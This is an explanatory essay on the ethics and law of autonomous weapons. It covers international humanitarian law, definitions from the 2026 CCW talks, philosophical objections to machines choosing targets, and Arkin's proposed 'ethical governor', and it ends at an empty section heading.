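# Moral judgement and common sense in autonomous weapons

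## Autonomous weapons and the human capacities they lack

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Navies and armies have used some of these weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Since 2014 states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular arms. Much of the debate, there and among philosophers, lawyers and soldiers, concerns the human capacities these weapons lack. They do not weigh right and wrong, they have at best a limited grasp of what the people around them intend, and they feel nothing for those people. People disagree about whether this makes the weapons more or less acceptable.

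### The girl on the mountain

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now writes on military technology, describes in *Army of None* (2018) an incident that many later discussions cite. In the spring of 2004, his sniper team was on a mountain on the Afghanistan–Pakistan border, scouting possible Taliban routes. The men had taken up their position in the dark, and a farmer spotted them early in the day. Scharre told Freethink that they expected fighters and were ready for them. Instead, a girl of perhaps five or six walked out of the village with two goats. She circled the team, glancing at it often, and the men realised that she had a radio and was reporting their position. Burt (2018), in an article on the book for the group Drone Wars UK, adds that the team moved away and regrouped somewhere safer. Taliban fighters did arrive soon after the girl left.

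Under the laws of war, the girl may well have been a lawful target. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the rule depends on conduct, with no minimum age. Whether she was taking part depended on what she was doing with the radio, which the men had to infer. Even if she was a lawful target, the law permitted them to shoot her but did not require it. According to Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre said that shooting the child was not an option for the team, because it would have been wrong. When the men later discussed what they would do in a similar situation, nobody raised shooting as an option.

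Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the body of law that limits how wars are fought, are relevant to the case and to nearly every argument about autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. The girl's radio mattered because it may have temporarily made her a lawful target.

Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If the girl was a lawful target, her death would not have counted as civilian harm, though the death of a villager standing near her would have.

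Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify a target, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that proves unlawful. If the men had been unsure whether she was scouting or herding, this rule would have required them to keep watching.

IHL also protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. That status can change in seconds. Laurent Gisel heads the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the Geneva Conventions. In Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern*, a Romanian report from November 2026, he says that a fighter may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires, and that the machine might not register the change.

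### Four capacities

People who say that a machine lacks "humanity" or "judgement" usually mean several things at once. At least four are worth distinguishing, because they had different effects in the girl's case, and one of them counted against her.

Common sense is everyday knowledge of how people and things behave, and it lets someone notice that a literal reading of data or orders is wrong. A child with goats is an ordinary sight on an Afghan hillside, and a system that sorted objects into categories would probably have labelled her a civilian and moved on. The Rangers recognised her as a scout because they knew that goats do not need herding in a circle around a hidden sniper team. Just before this story, Scharre tells one in which common sense corrected the opposite error, a false alarm. Stanislav Petrov was a Soviet officer whose satellite warning system reported an American missile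 attack in 1983. He went with his gut and correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had set off the alarm.

Understanding intention means working out what someone is trying to do. In the girl's case, it revealed that her strange walk was a way of reporting to the Taliban, which exposed her to lawful attack. A machine that could not recognise her purpose would most likely have left her alone, while one that recognised it but had only the legal rule to apply would have had grounds to fire. Understanding her situation also meant recognising that a child of that age had probably not chosen the errand and can hardly have known what harm a radio call might bring to the men she was watching.

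WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, on the usual worry about autonomous weapons, which is that they will miss the contextual signals that separate a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to give up. Reading intention better would save a life in that case, but it could condemn a person who is in fact trying to fight.

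Moral judgement is the weighing of facts, values and rules in deciding whether to use force in a particular situation. It led the Rangers to conclude that they should not shoot the girl, even if they were permitted to. The men could move away. The girl had information but no weapon, and she was a small child whom adults had very likely sent. These facts do little to change her legal position if she was scouting, but a person deciding what to do would give each of them weight.

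The story is weaker evidence of empathy, the sensing or sharing of what another person feels, than readers tend to assume. Empathy may well have ruled out shooting the girl before anybody thought of arguing for it. But a soldier can refuse on principle to kill a child while feeling very little, and another can feel a great deal for her and still fire to protect his friends. Scharre's own word is "wrong", which expresses a judgement. The case is consistent with empathy explaining all of the restraint, some of it, or none.

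The case also does not prove that a weapon needs any of the four capacities to spare her. An engineer could write a rule against firing on children, and if the sensors could distinguish a child from an adult at that distance, the weapon would have held its fire without understanding why. The trouble would come in a case for which the engineer had written no rule. Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever people had programmed it to do.

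### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have now agreed on a description of these weapons. The chair of the CCW's expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported that the group had adopted its final report, including a characterisation of the weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A day before adoption, he had asked delegates to leave the relevant paragraph alone because it "might also still change", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The wording that follows is therefore from the December 2025 draft, not the adopted text.

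The draft *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) describes such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by ..." in carrying out those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target, or if someone can use it merely to injure people or destroy objects. The draft also allows states to revise the description later or exclude certain types of system.

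Hours before adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood its final version. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so it applies based on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. He added that if the people planning an attack have picked out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target. If they have named only a class of targets, and the system determines which objects within that class to attack, the system is selecting the target and the description applies. A campaigner from the coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that states had diluted the text in the last hours.

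Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as what distinguishes autonomous weapons from similar weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) explains that the weapon carries a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target, and is triggered when something in its surroundings matches that profile. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. An anti-personnel mine works this way, with weight as the profile, so an autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence.

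A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, however much AI it carries, because a person controls it. Civilians in Ukraine have described drones "hunting" them as they shop or go to school, and WGCU reports that people still control these weapons from a distance. Humans choose what happens to those civilians, so human control does not guarantee mercy.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve and applies no force itself. The main American example is the Maven Smart System. These tools are already in wide use, and some analysts think they matter more than the weapons on the Geneva agenda. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy connects AI in target generation with the 2026 war against Iran, in which American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets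 a day. In the same article, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks what supervision would stop the operator from becoming a rubber stamp. If the operator approves every target within a second, the difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon is mostly formal.

Autonomous weapons are also hard to separate from supervised ones. Specialists describe a human as "in the loop" when the weapon cannot work without a person's action, "on the loop" when a person supervises and can step in, and "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) applies these categories to a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. A commander can switch the gun off, which suggests he is on the loop, but the gun selects its own targets once it is on. The entry concludes that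 the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is one of degree. It also distinguishes all existing weapons from an imagined machine with moral agency, which could debate the merits of its actions. In this debate, "autonomous" refers to selecting and attacking targets, not to the free will that philosophers mean by the word.

### What is in use in 2026

What is firmly known about autonomous weapons concerns older systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists four that the United States and other countries have fielded for decades: the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Patriot air and missile defence system, and loitering munitions of the Harpy class. Under defined conditions, each can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for every shot. Gisel explains that missiles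 approach ships so fast that the crew supervises the defences without approving each interception, and that the risk to civilians at sea is limited. He is more worried about offensive weapons that search for targets, such as munitions that detect and destroy radars, because civilians may also depend on those radars. In 2021 the ICRC said autonomous weapons were typically used against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision, but it already saw military interest in loosening all of these limits.

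Accounts of newer weapons conflict. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development" and noted that US policy does not prohibit them. That November, AFP reported in Gulf News that they were not yet in widespread use, but that analysts had noted deployments by Russia in Ukraine and by the United States in Iran. The same month, WGCU cited experts who said weapons that choose their own targets and decide to kill were still months away.

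Particular incidents are also unclear. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that drones with no human oversight had killed a couple of Russian soldiers two years earlier. In August the New York Times reported that a Russian drone guided entirely by AI had killed three Ukrainians. Both claims remain unproven, and the first comes from an industry with a commercial interest in such weapons.

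Autonomous attacks are hard to confirm, partly because a crater does not show whether somebody approved the strike. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, notes that public information often fails to establish how far people were involved in an individual attack. The agreed description of an autonomous weapon is also based on capability, so it can cover a drone with an autonomous mode even when a pilot is flying it by hand. A count of autonomous weapons in use would therefore differ greatly from a count of autonomous killings. Weapons that select their own targets have been in service for a long time, chiefly against missiles and radars. It is plausible and widely reported that they are now used to hunt people, but the public evidence for any single case is thin.

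### Three positions

Some critics hold that only someone who understands what it is to kill may decide to kill, so a machine's choice of a human target is wrong even where the law would allow the shot. Others think that a machine without fear, anger or fatigue could follow the rules better than soldiers do. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command expressing this hope in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." A third group, which includes many governments and military lawyers, holds that the machine need not exercise the judgement itself, because a commander who knows the weapon and the setting can do so beforehand, when deciding where, when and against what to use it.

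## The view that only someone who understands killing may decide to kill

Some philosophers think people should not let a machine choose whom to kill, even if it chooses more accurately than a soldier. Killing a person is so serious, in their view, that whoever decides to do it must be able to understand what it means to end a life. A soldier can understand that the man in his sights has a life of his own and is about to lose it. He can ask whether the shot is necessary, decline to take it, and answer for it afterwards. A machine, they argue, can do none of this. Better engineering would resolve many other complaints about autonomous weapons. For example, better cameras and more training may stop a machine from mistaking a farmer's hoe for a rifle. These philosophers think their objection would remain after all such improvements.

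Philosophers call such an objection deontological, meaning that it rests on duties and limits, whatever the results. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, set a strict test under which a deontological objection must still count against using autonomous weapons even if they won a just war with the fewest possible deaths among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops.

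### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two arguments meant to pass that test. One concerns rules. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs it on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people can reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
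2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

A further premise makes this an argument against using the weapons. Under just war theory, the tradition of thought about when people may go to war and whom they may kill in it, those who fight must be moral agents, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

Purves and his co-authors focus mostly on the second premise, which has respectable support. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that people judge by the particulars of each case, without general principles. The rule against firing on children, for example, would have spared the girl on the Afghan border, but it needs an exception for a fifteen-year-old with a rocket launcher. That exception needs to be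 qualified in turn if he drops the launcher and runs. A person who knows why children deserve special care can deal with each case without having the rule revised first.

The first premise is much weaker. Danaher points out that Purves and his co-authors barely defend it, and that there are other ways to build a machine. In machine learning, developers give a system many sample cases, and it derives its own principles from them instead of following principles written by the developers. He also mentions brain emulation, the speculative idea of reproducing a human brain's workings in silicon. Since he wrote, learning from examples has become the usual way to build systems that recognise objects or handle language, so the premise no longer describes most of the AI that a new weapon would carry.

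A defender could answer that a trained system is still a program that executes instructions one step at a time. That rescues the premise by widening "codifiable" to cover anything a computer can calculate, including millions of numerical settings that no human could read as a moral code. The second premise would then have to claim that no calculation could match a good person's verdicts. McDowell and Dancy did not show this. They gave reasons to doubt that anyone can capture morality in principles people could state and follow. Purves and his co-authors also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that a list of instructions could reproduce the tacit, intuitive knowledge behind human decisions. But people cannot spell out tacit knowledge, and they usually pass it on by example.

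McDowell's unexpected case returns in another form, because a trained system may respond badly to a scene unlike any in its training. But engineers can measure how often that happens and try to reduce it, and Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that no engineering could remove. They reply that they may be mistaken about morality or about machines, but that if they are right, they are right about every future machine. Danaher finds their claims about both too uncertain to support a ban, and the growth of machine learning has strengthened his doubt. The rules argument fails as a claim about all possible machines, but it leaves the suspicion that a machine might, without judging anything, give the answer a good person would give.

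### Killing for the right reasons

The other argument of Purves and colleagues takes up that suspicion. Suppose that a machine picks exactly the targets a conscientious soldier would pick. In outline:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons, for instance because the target is an enemy fighter and killing him is necessary.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
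3. Machines have no such states.
4. Therefore a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, however well it chooses.
5. Therefore there is a serious moral objection to letting it choose.

Support for the first premise comes from soldiers who break no rule but still seem to do something wrong. One example is a racist who fights in a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He kills only lawful targets, but always out of hatred. Most people would think worse of his killings than of the same killings by a soldier with better motives. Purves and colleagues also discuss a sociopath, who cannot appreciate moral reasons at all. He is more like a machine than the racist is, because neither he nor the machine acts from bad motives. They say an army may fail to screen out every sociopath, but that it would be worse to adopt a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight.

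In their later paper, Skerker and colleagues concede that the argument "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would favour replacing them. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) goes further. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but because nobody can guarantee it, he thinks it morally preferable to send a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones. Soldiers would be preferable only in an idealised army, and even then the lives that the weapons might save could make the weapons the better choice.

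Young's argument depends on the claim that having no reason is better than risking a bad one. Judging by the example of the sociopath, many people would probably disagree. But people distrust a sociopath with a rifle partly because they expect him to do something terrible another day, and it is hard to set that expectation aside while imagining him behave perfectly. Some of their unease may therefore be about danger, which better testing could reduce in a machine.

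The third premise is also less certain than it seems. If a belief is whatever plays a certain role in guiding behaviour, a system that registers a man as armed and acts accordingly may have something like a belief. Skerker and colleagues think that beliefs and desires probably require consciousness, but the question is unsettled.

Missiles and artillery raise a different problem for this view. When a mortar shell kills someone, the reasons that count are the gunner's, since the shell has none. Perhaps a commander's reasons are likewise enough when she launches an autonomous weapon. Purves and colleagues reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses whom to kill. They accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, because the ordinary mine makes no choice. They would still count the new mine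 as an improvement, since ordinary mines kill civilians too.

It is not obvious why the clever mine should count as choosing. On the ICRC's account, an ordinary mine is already an autonomous weapon, and nobody supposes that it deliberates. Purves and colleagues need the machine to be enough like an agent to make the choice itself, but not enough like one to have reasons for it. A more defensible version of the argument drops the idea that the machine decides. A soldier on the spot would have considered the particular man being targeted and had reasons for shooting him or letting him go. When a weapon replaces the soldier, nobody considers that man. The commander had reasons, possibly good ones, for attacking a type of target in a certain area, but those reasons did not concern him as an individual.

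The objection that Purves and colleagues make to autonomous weapons also applies to driverless cars, in a rare kind of accident. They had complained that earlier objections to the weapons would also rule out such cars, and hoped that theirs would not. But a car that can avoid one pedestrian only by hitting another also determines who dies, and it has no reasons either. Cars are for carrying passengers and rarely face such a crisis, while a weapon for attacking people raises the question whenever it works. The lives that safer driving saves could easily outweigh the objection to cars. Purves and colleagues allow the same weighing for weapons. They argue that there is a strong reason against autonomous killing, which a large enough moral advantage could defeat, rather than an absolute prohibition.

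### A duty not to delegate

In 2012, the philosopher Peter Asaro asked who has the authority to decide to kill. According to Sharkey (2019) in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Asaro thinks that IHL presupposes human fighters. Unlike the rules of chess, its rules require interpretation, and he concludes from this that we have a duty not to let unsupervised machines use lethal force. A general can delegate authority to a lieutenant because the lieutenant is also a responsible person, whom the general must then oversee. A machine cannot take on the responsibility, so in Asaro's view nobody can give it the authority.

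He compares this with justice in the courts, which requires a person to consider the evidence, think through competing interpretations and reach an informed opinion. A defendant could fairly object to a verdict from software, even if the software had a better record than the judge. The comparison is strongest where someone's status is in doubt, as the girl's was, and weaker for a uniformed soldier, whom the enemy may lawfully shoot in his sleep without a hearing.

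Asaro sensibly argues that if machines can tell fighters from civilians better than people do, they should advise the person who decides. This keeps most of the benefit, but it is least practical where armed forces most want autonomy, when the enemy is jamming the radio link or the engagement is too fast for anyone to follow. Asaro also insists that having a human present is not enough, because a rushed and poorly trained operator may be no better than an automaton.

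The duty rules out autonomous weapons only if switching one on delegates a decision about a person's life. A commander who sends a munition against a radar on an empty hillside delegates very little. A commander who sends it into a town to look for armed men has not decided which people it will kill or whether each of them is a fighter. Asaro's argument is strong against the second use but has little force against the first, though he means it to cover both.

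### Dignity

In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, raised practical and principled concerns about autonomous weapons. Sharkey quotes his list of what the machines lack, which includes "common sense", "appreciation of the larger picture" and an understanding of people's intentions. In that report and in later work, Heyns also appealed to dignity, drawing on Immanuel Kant's idea that a person is an end in himself and never merely a thing to use or discard. He argued that a machine that selects a man for death reduces him to an object for destruction and gives him no chance to appeal to his enemy's humanity. Heyns thought that the people in whose name the machine kills also lose the opportunity to make the moral decision themselves.

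Sharkey supports a ban, but she doubts that campaigners should base their case on dignity alone. The word has several meanings, and under some of them other weapons and technologies also violate dignity. She lists Dieter Birnbacher among earlier critics of relying on the concept. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, observes that people invoke dignity both for and against physician-assisted suicide.

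Leveringhaus also argues that someone who programs a weapon to attack enemy fighters has already decided that enemy fighters should die. The weapon only selects which of them to attack. He compares this to a gunner firing a mortar towards enemy positions. Nobody may ever know why the shell killed one man and not another, except that the dead man was a combatant in the wrong place. If the gunner did not violate that man's dignity, Leveringhaus does not see how a machine violates a fighter's dignity by selecting him.

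A critic could reply that the gunner at least values his own life and knows what his shells do. Leveringhaus answers by pointing to the NATO pilots who bombed from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war and never saw their targets. He finds it hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. He concludes that either all these forms of killing threaten dignity, which would help the case for pacifism, or none of them does.

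That conclusion does not follow, because autonomous killing might offend against dignity more than bombing from a great height does. But anyone who argues this has given up the claim that autonomous weapons are a special case, and has to identify what makes them worse. The best candidate is Heyns's point about appealing to an enemy. A man can plead with a soldier standing in front of him, but not with a mortar shell or with a pilot at 15,000 feet who will not hear him. Dignity therefore gives a much stronger reason against a machine that replaces someone close enough to respond than against one that replaces artillery.

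### Respect for the enemy

Robert Sparrow's 2016 argument concerns the relationship between killer and target. As Skerker and colleagues explain, he takes it from Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972), where Nagel held that even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons. Sparrow infers that an attacker has to acknowledge the features that make a particular person a legitimate target. When a machine selects the target, it cannot acknowledge anything, and in some sense nobody has decided whether that person should live, which Sparrow calls "profoundly disrespectful".

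Sparrow anticipates the reply that the machine is only a tool and the relationship is between the officer who launches it and whoever dies. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know whom she is killing either, and few people conclude that she has treated them as less than human. So he argues that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no pain, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. If most people think sending a robot to kill also expresses contempt, as he thinks a survey suggests, then by convention it does express contempt.

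Skerker and colleagues are unconvinced, arguing that poison gas and napalm are evil because they cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. Sparrow's example of the corpse already answers that, since mutilating a corpse causes no suffering. Skerker and colleagues are more persuasive when they ask for a critical look at the survey before anyone treats it as decisive. Conventions also change. If people grew used to autonomous weapons, the insult and the objection would both fade, so this is a poor basis for a permanent moral barrier. While the convention lasts, however, a commander who ignores it does express something to the enemy, whatever she privately intends.

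To better justify the same intuition, Skerker and colleagues propose that soldiers on opposing sides are parties to an unwritten "martial contract". Each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked, but only when the attacker can reason morally and understand the value of a life. They argue that a machine cannot understand that value because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. A commander also cannot transfer his permission to kill to something that cannot bear the duties that come with it. If he sends a machine anyway, he breaks the contract and wrongs the soldiers it attacks.

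This contract depends on the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill, whichever side is in the right. Skerker and colleagues admit that the doctrine is controversial, and they leave aside the harder case of conscripts, who did not volunteer for the contract. They mainly want to explain why people find autonomous killing grotesque, and their explanation could be correct even if the doctrine is false. It is weaker as a justification, because soldiers have long known that mines might kill them, and it is hard to show that their unwritten contract permits mines but excludes a more discriminating weapon.

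### The freedom to hold fire

Leveringhaus rejects the dignity objection but defends a more modest argument about human agency. A soldier ordered to kill can still refuse, whereas an autonomous weapon that has selected a human target will carry out its programming. He says that such a weapon makes it impossible to revise a decision to kill, because it removes people from the point of attack. His argument fits what Scharre's team did on the Afghan border more closely than the other arguments do.

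One of the three challenges Leveringhaus considers is that enemy combatants have no moral claim against being killed, so it is unclear why anyone should want to spare them. He replies that rights are only part of morality, and that pity, empathy or mercy can be good reasons not to kill. A permissible killing may still be undesirable, he argues, particularly when the victim has done nothing except wear a uniform in the wrong place.

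Another objection is that modern weapons have already taken most of this freedom away. Leveringhaus accepts much of this, but points out that a bomber pilot must still press the button, whereas an autonomous weapon removes the person entirely after launch. He also thinks a supervised weapon is nearly as troubling if its supervisor has almost no chance to override it, and he would rather judge existing weapons more harshly than give up his argument.

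The last challenge is that saving enough lives could justify replacing the soldier, since on this view killing an enemy combatant violates no right of his. Leveringhaus agrees, adding only that the number of lives saved must be large and that defenders of the weapons have to prove it.

This objection depends on fewer contested ideas than any other principled objection. It requires no theory of consciousness or definition of dignity, and it explains why a sniper's decision differs from a mortar's trajectory. A designer could restore part of the freedom to spare a lawful target by adding a recall command, or a rule to break off when a target raises his hands, but a rule covers only the situations somebody foresaw. The objection's weakness is that a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target is also free to murder an unlawful one, so the value of this freedom depends partly on how soldiers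 use it.

### Heller's critique and the answer to it

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued against all objections of this kind in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2023. Schwarz and Renic quote him throughout their reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, which the same journal published in 2025.

Heller thinks that a human, by programming a weapon, determines which kinds of people and objects it will attack, and that the critics are wrong to treat the weapon as though it decided the way a person does. He adds that the distance between intention and effect is not new. He cites the CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a homing torpedo, and "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers choose where to shoot without identifying individual targets. He also thinks that the critics think too highly of human beings. After listing many cognitive biases, he concludes that, on obeying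 IHL, "humans are the problem, not the solution".

Schwarz and Renic answer that the critics' concern is that a machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgement, and that this concern does not require believing that machines decide or that soldiers are good. Heller grants that nobody can know in advance every target an autonomous weapon will attack, so, they argue, programming it cannot be the same as deciding in the moment to kill. This is a good reply, and it supports the version of the right-reasons argument in which the machine decides nothing and nobody has considered the person it kills.

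Schwarz and Renic's answer on reconnaissance by fire is weaker. They say that a soldier who shoots into a hedge may not know who is there but understands what it means to kill a human being. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may understand this too. If her understanding is insufficient because she has not considered the particular person, so is the soldier's. Schwarz and Renic could accept this and condemn both practices, or they could look for a difference other than the soldier's general understanding of killing.

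Schwarz and Renic answer Heller partly by questioning how well the machines perform. Heller supports his confidence in machine vision with a company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, and with a figure of nearly 95% for a product that detects weapons. Schwarz and Renic trace the second figure to a promotional video for a system meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels, which is very little evidence of how it would perform on a battlefield. They are right to be suspicious, but better evidence could answer this objection, so it does not support their stronger claim that the gap between machines and people makes autonomous weapons intrinsically evil.

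### What the principle may cost

Heller's hardest challenge to the objections is that, if they hold whatever the results, they would forbid autonomous weapons even where using them meant fewer civilian deaths. Danaher, on Philosophical Disquisitions, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A soldier with sound moral judgement picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time, because he is slow and sometimes misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Insisting on the soldier would then mean fifteen more wrongful attacks in every hundred. No weapon has shown such a record, though the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that engineers could one day build machines that behave better than soldiers.

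People who accept the machine in Danaher's example need not believe that only the total of benefits and harms across people matters. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons within just war theory, which does not judge what is right by that total. Even among the objectors, Purves and colleagues allow that a large moral advantage could outweigh their objection, Leveringhaus asks only for a high bar, and Skerker and colleagues decline to say whether duties or results should prevail.

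Serious reasons remain against letting machines choose whom to kill, but none is enough on its own to justify a ban. Those that best withstand objections are Leveringhaus's argument about the freedom to hold fire, Asaro's about duty when someone's status is in doubt, and the complaint that nobody considered the person who died. All of them are strongest where a machine replaces someone who would have looked at the target first, and they hardly apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

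Even there, the wrong people bear the risk. Most of these arguments are meant to protect the fighter being targeted, who may lawfully be killed either way, but the extra mistakes in Danaher's example would mostly harm civilians. A civilian living near the fighting could reasonably ask why she should face four times the risk so that an enemy soldier is killed by someone who understands killing.

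## The view that machines without emotion could kill more justly

Some engineers and philosophers argue that much of the danger to civilians in war comes from the psychology of soldiers, and that a weapon without fear or anger could kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case for this. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he writes that he does not expect such a machine to behave perfectly in battle, but is convinced that it can behave better than people do.

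### Fear, anger and the first shot

A soldier at a checkpoint sees a car speeding towards him. The driver may be a suicide bomber or a father whose brakes have failed. Waiting to find out could get the soldier killed, so he has a strong reason to fire early. A robot could wait, and if the driver were a bomber, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier. Arkin thinks machines could therefore protect civilians by accepting risks that soldiers learn about in training but some find hard to take in practice.

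A targeting program also lacks the motives that can lead soldiers to commit war crimes. Among the causes of these crimes, Arkin lists heavy losses that make troops want revenge, contemptuous names for the enemy, frustration, and pleasure in the power to kill. He relies partly on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq to argue that such conduct is common.

Arkin also hopes machines will avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks it contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The contrast with machines is less clear here, because software can produce a mistaken reading without any stress, as Petrov's warning system did.

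Arkin's other reasons are that robots could have better sensors, combine information faster, and report violations by the soldiers beside them. An army could have these benefits without letting a machine choose its targets. It could also have much of the benefit of waiting, since the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no danger from the car either. The added benefit of autonomy is that it removes the pilot's anger, tiredness and prejudice.

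### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his colleagues designed a component called the "ethical governor" to keep an autonomous weapon within the law. They named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. Arkin summarises the design in a paper for the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2017). The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the machinery that carries it out, and it works in five steps.

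1. The robot's control software proposes an attack. The governor converts data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks these statements against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may fire. A single breach stops the attack.
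3. It looks for an obligation to attack, which must come from a human commander. Without one, the weapon holds its fire even if the attack would be lawful.
4. It estimates the harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it compares the points from which the robot could release it and looks for the one that would destroy the target with the least death and damage. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5, it tries a less powerful weapon.
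5. It permits the attack or vetoes it. After a veto, it reports the reason so that the robot or its commander can plan something else.

Arkin's team tested this in a simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The control software proposes an attack. The convoy is inside the permitted area, no prohibition protects it, and the aircraft has orders to engage enemy convoys, so the governor compares release points for a 500-pound bomb. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, which the law forbids, and those that would damage the flats, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that damage. It finds a point that spares both buildings and permits the attack, although anyone in the taxi may die.

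Most of the hard questions need answers before this calculation starts. The system must have identified the vehicles as an enemy convoy rather than aid trucks, with a certainty above a threshold that people set before the mission. Its map must show the hospital, even if doctors opened it in a school last week. It needs reasonable estimates of how many people are in the flats and the taxi, how far the blast will reach and how much the convoy matters. If the crews have climbed out with their hands up, the sensors must have detected this. The researchers assumed that engineers would eventually solve target recognition, and their blast figures and limits on harm were hypothetical.

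Arkin lists recognition among the "daunting problems" that remain, but Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, thinks Arkin still underestimates it. A weapon would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while both it and the target were moving. Even identifying a weapon correctly may not be enough, because in many places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A badly wounded soldier can also look much like one lying in ambush.

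Arkin has suggested that a human operator could monitor the robot's reasoning and intervene, and others would have the weapon ask for help when it is unsure. Sparrow objects that a machine would need the same powers of deliberation to recognise that a moral question is too hard for it as to answer the question. This goes too far, since a junior doctor can often see that a case is unusual without being able to diagnose it. The greater danger is a machine that is wrong but confident, because it would not ask for help.

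Arkin's better reply is to limit where the weapons are used. In his contribution to Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* (2015), he proposes using them alongside soldiers, in wars between states, on narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone. Sparrow agrees that machines might become more reliable than people at identifying submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area. But a lack of emotion matters least against such targets, since a submarine, for example, carries few civilians on whom anyone could take revenge. Of the missions Arkin lists, clearing rooms is the one where a machine without emotion could save the most civilians, but it is probably also the one where civilians would be hardest for a machine to recognise.

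### Better than which soldiers?

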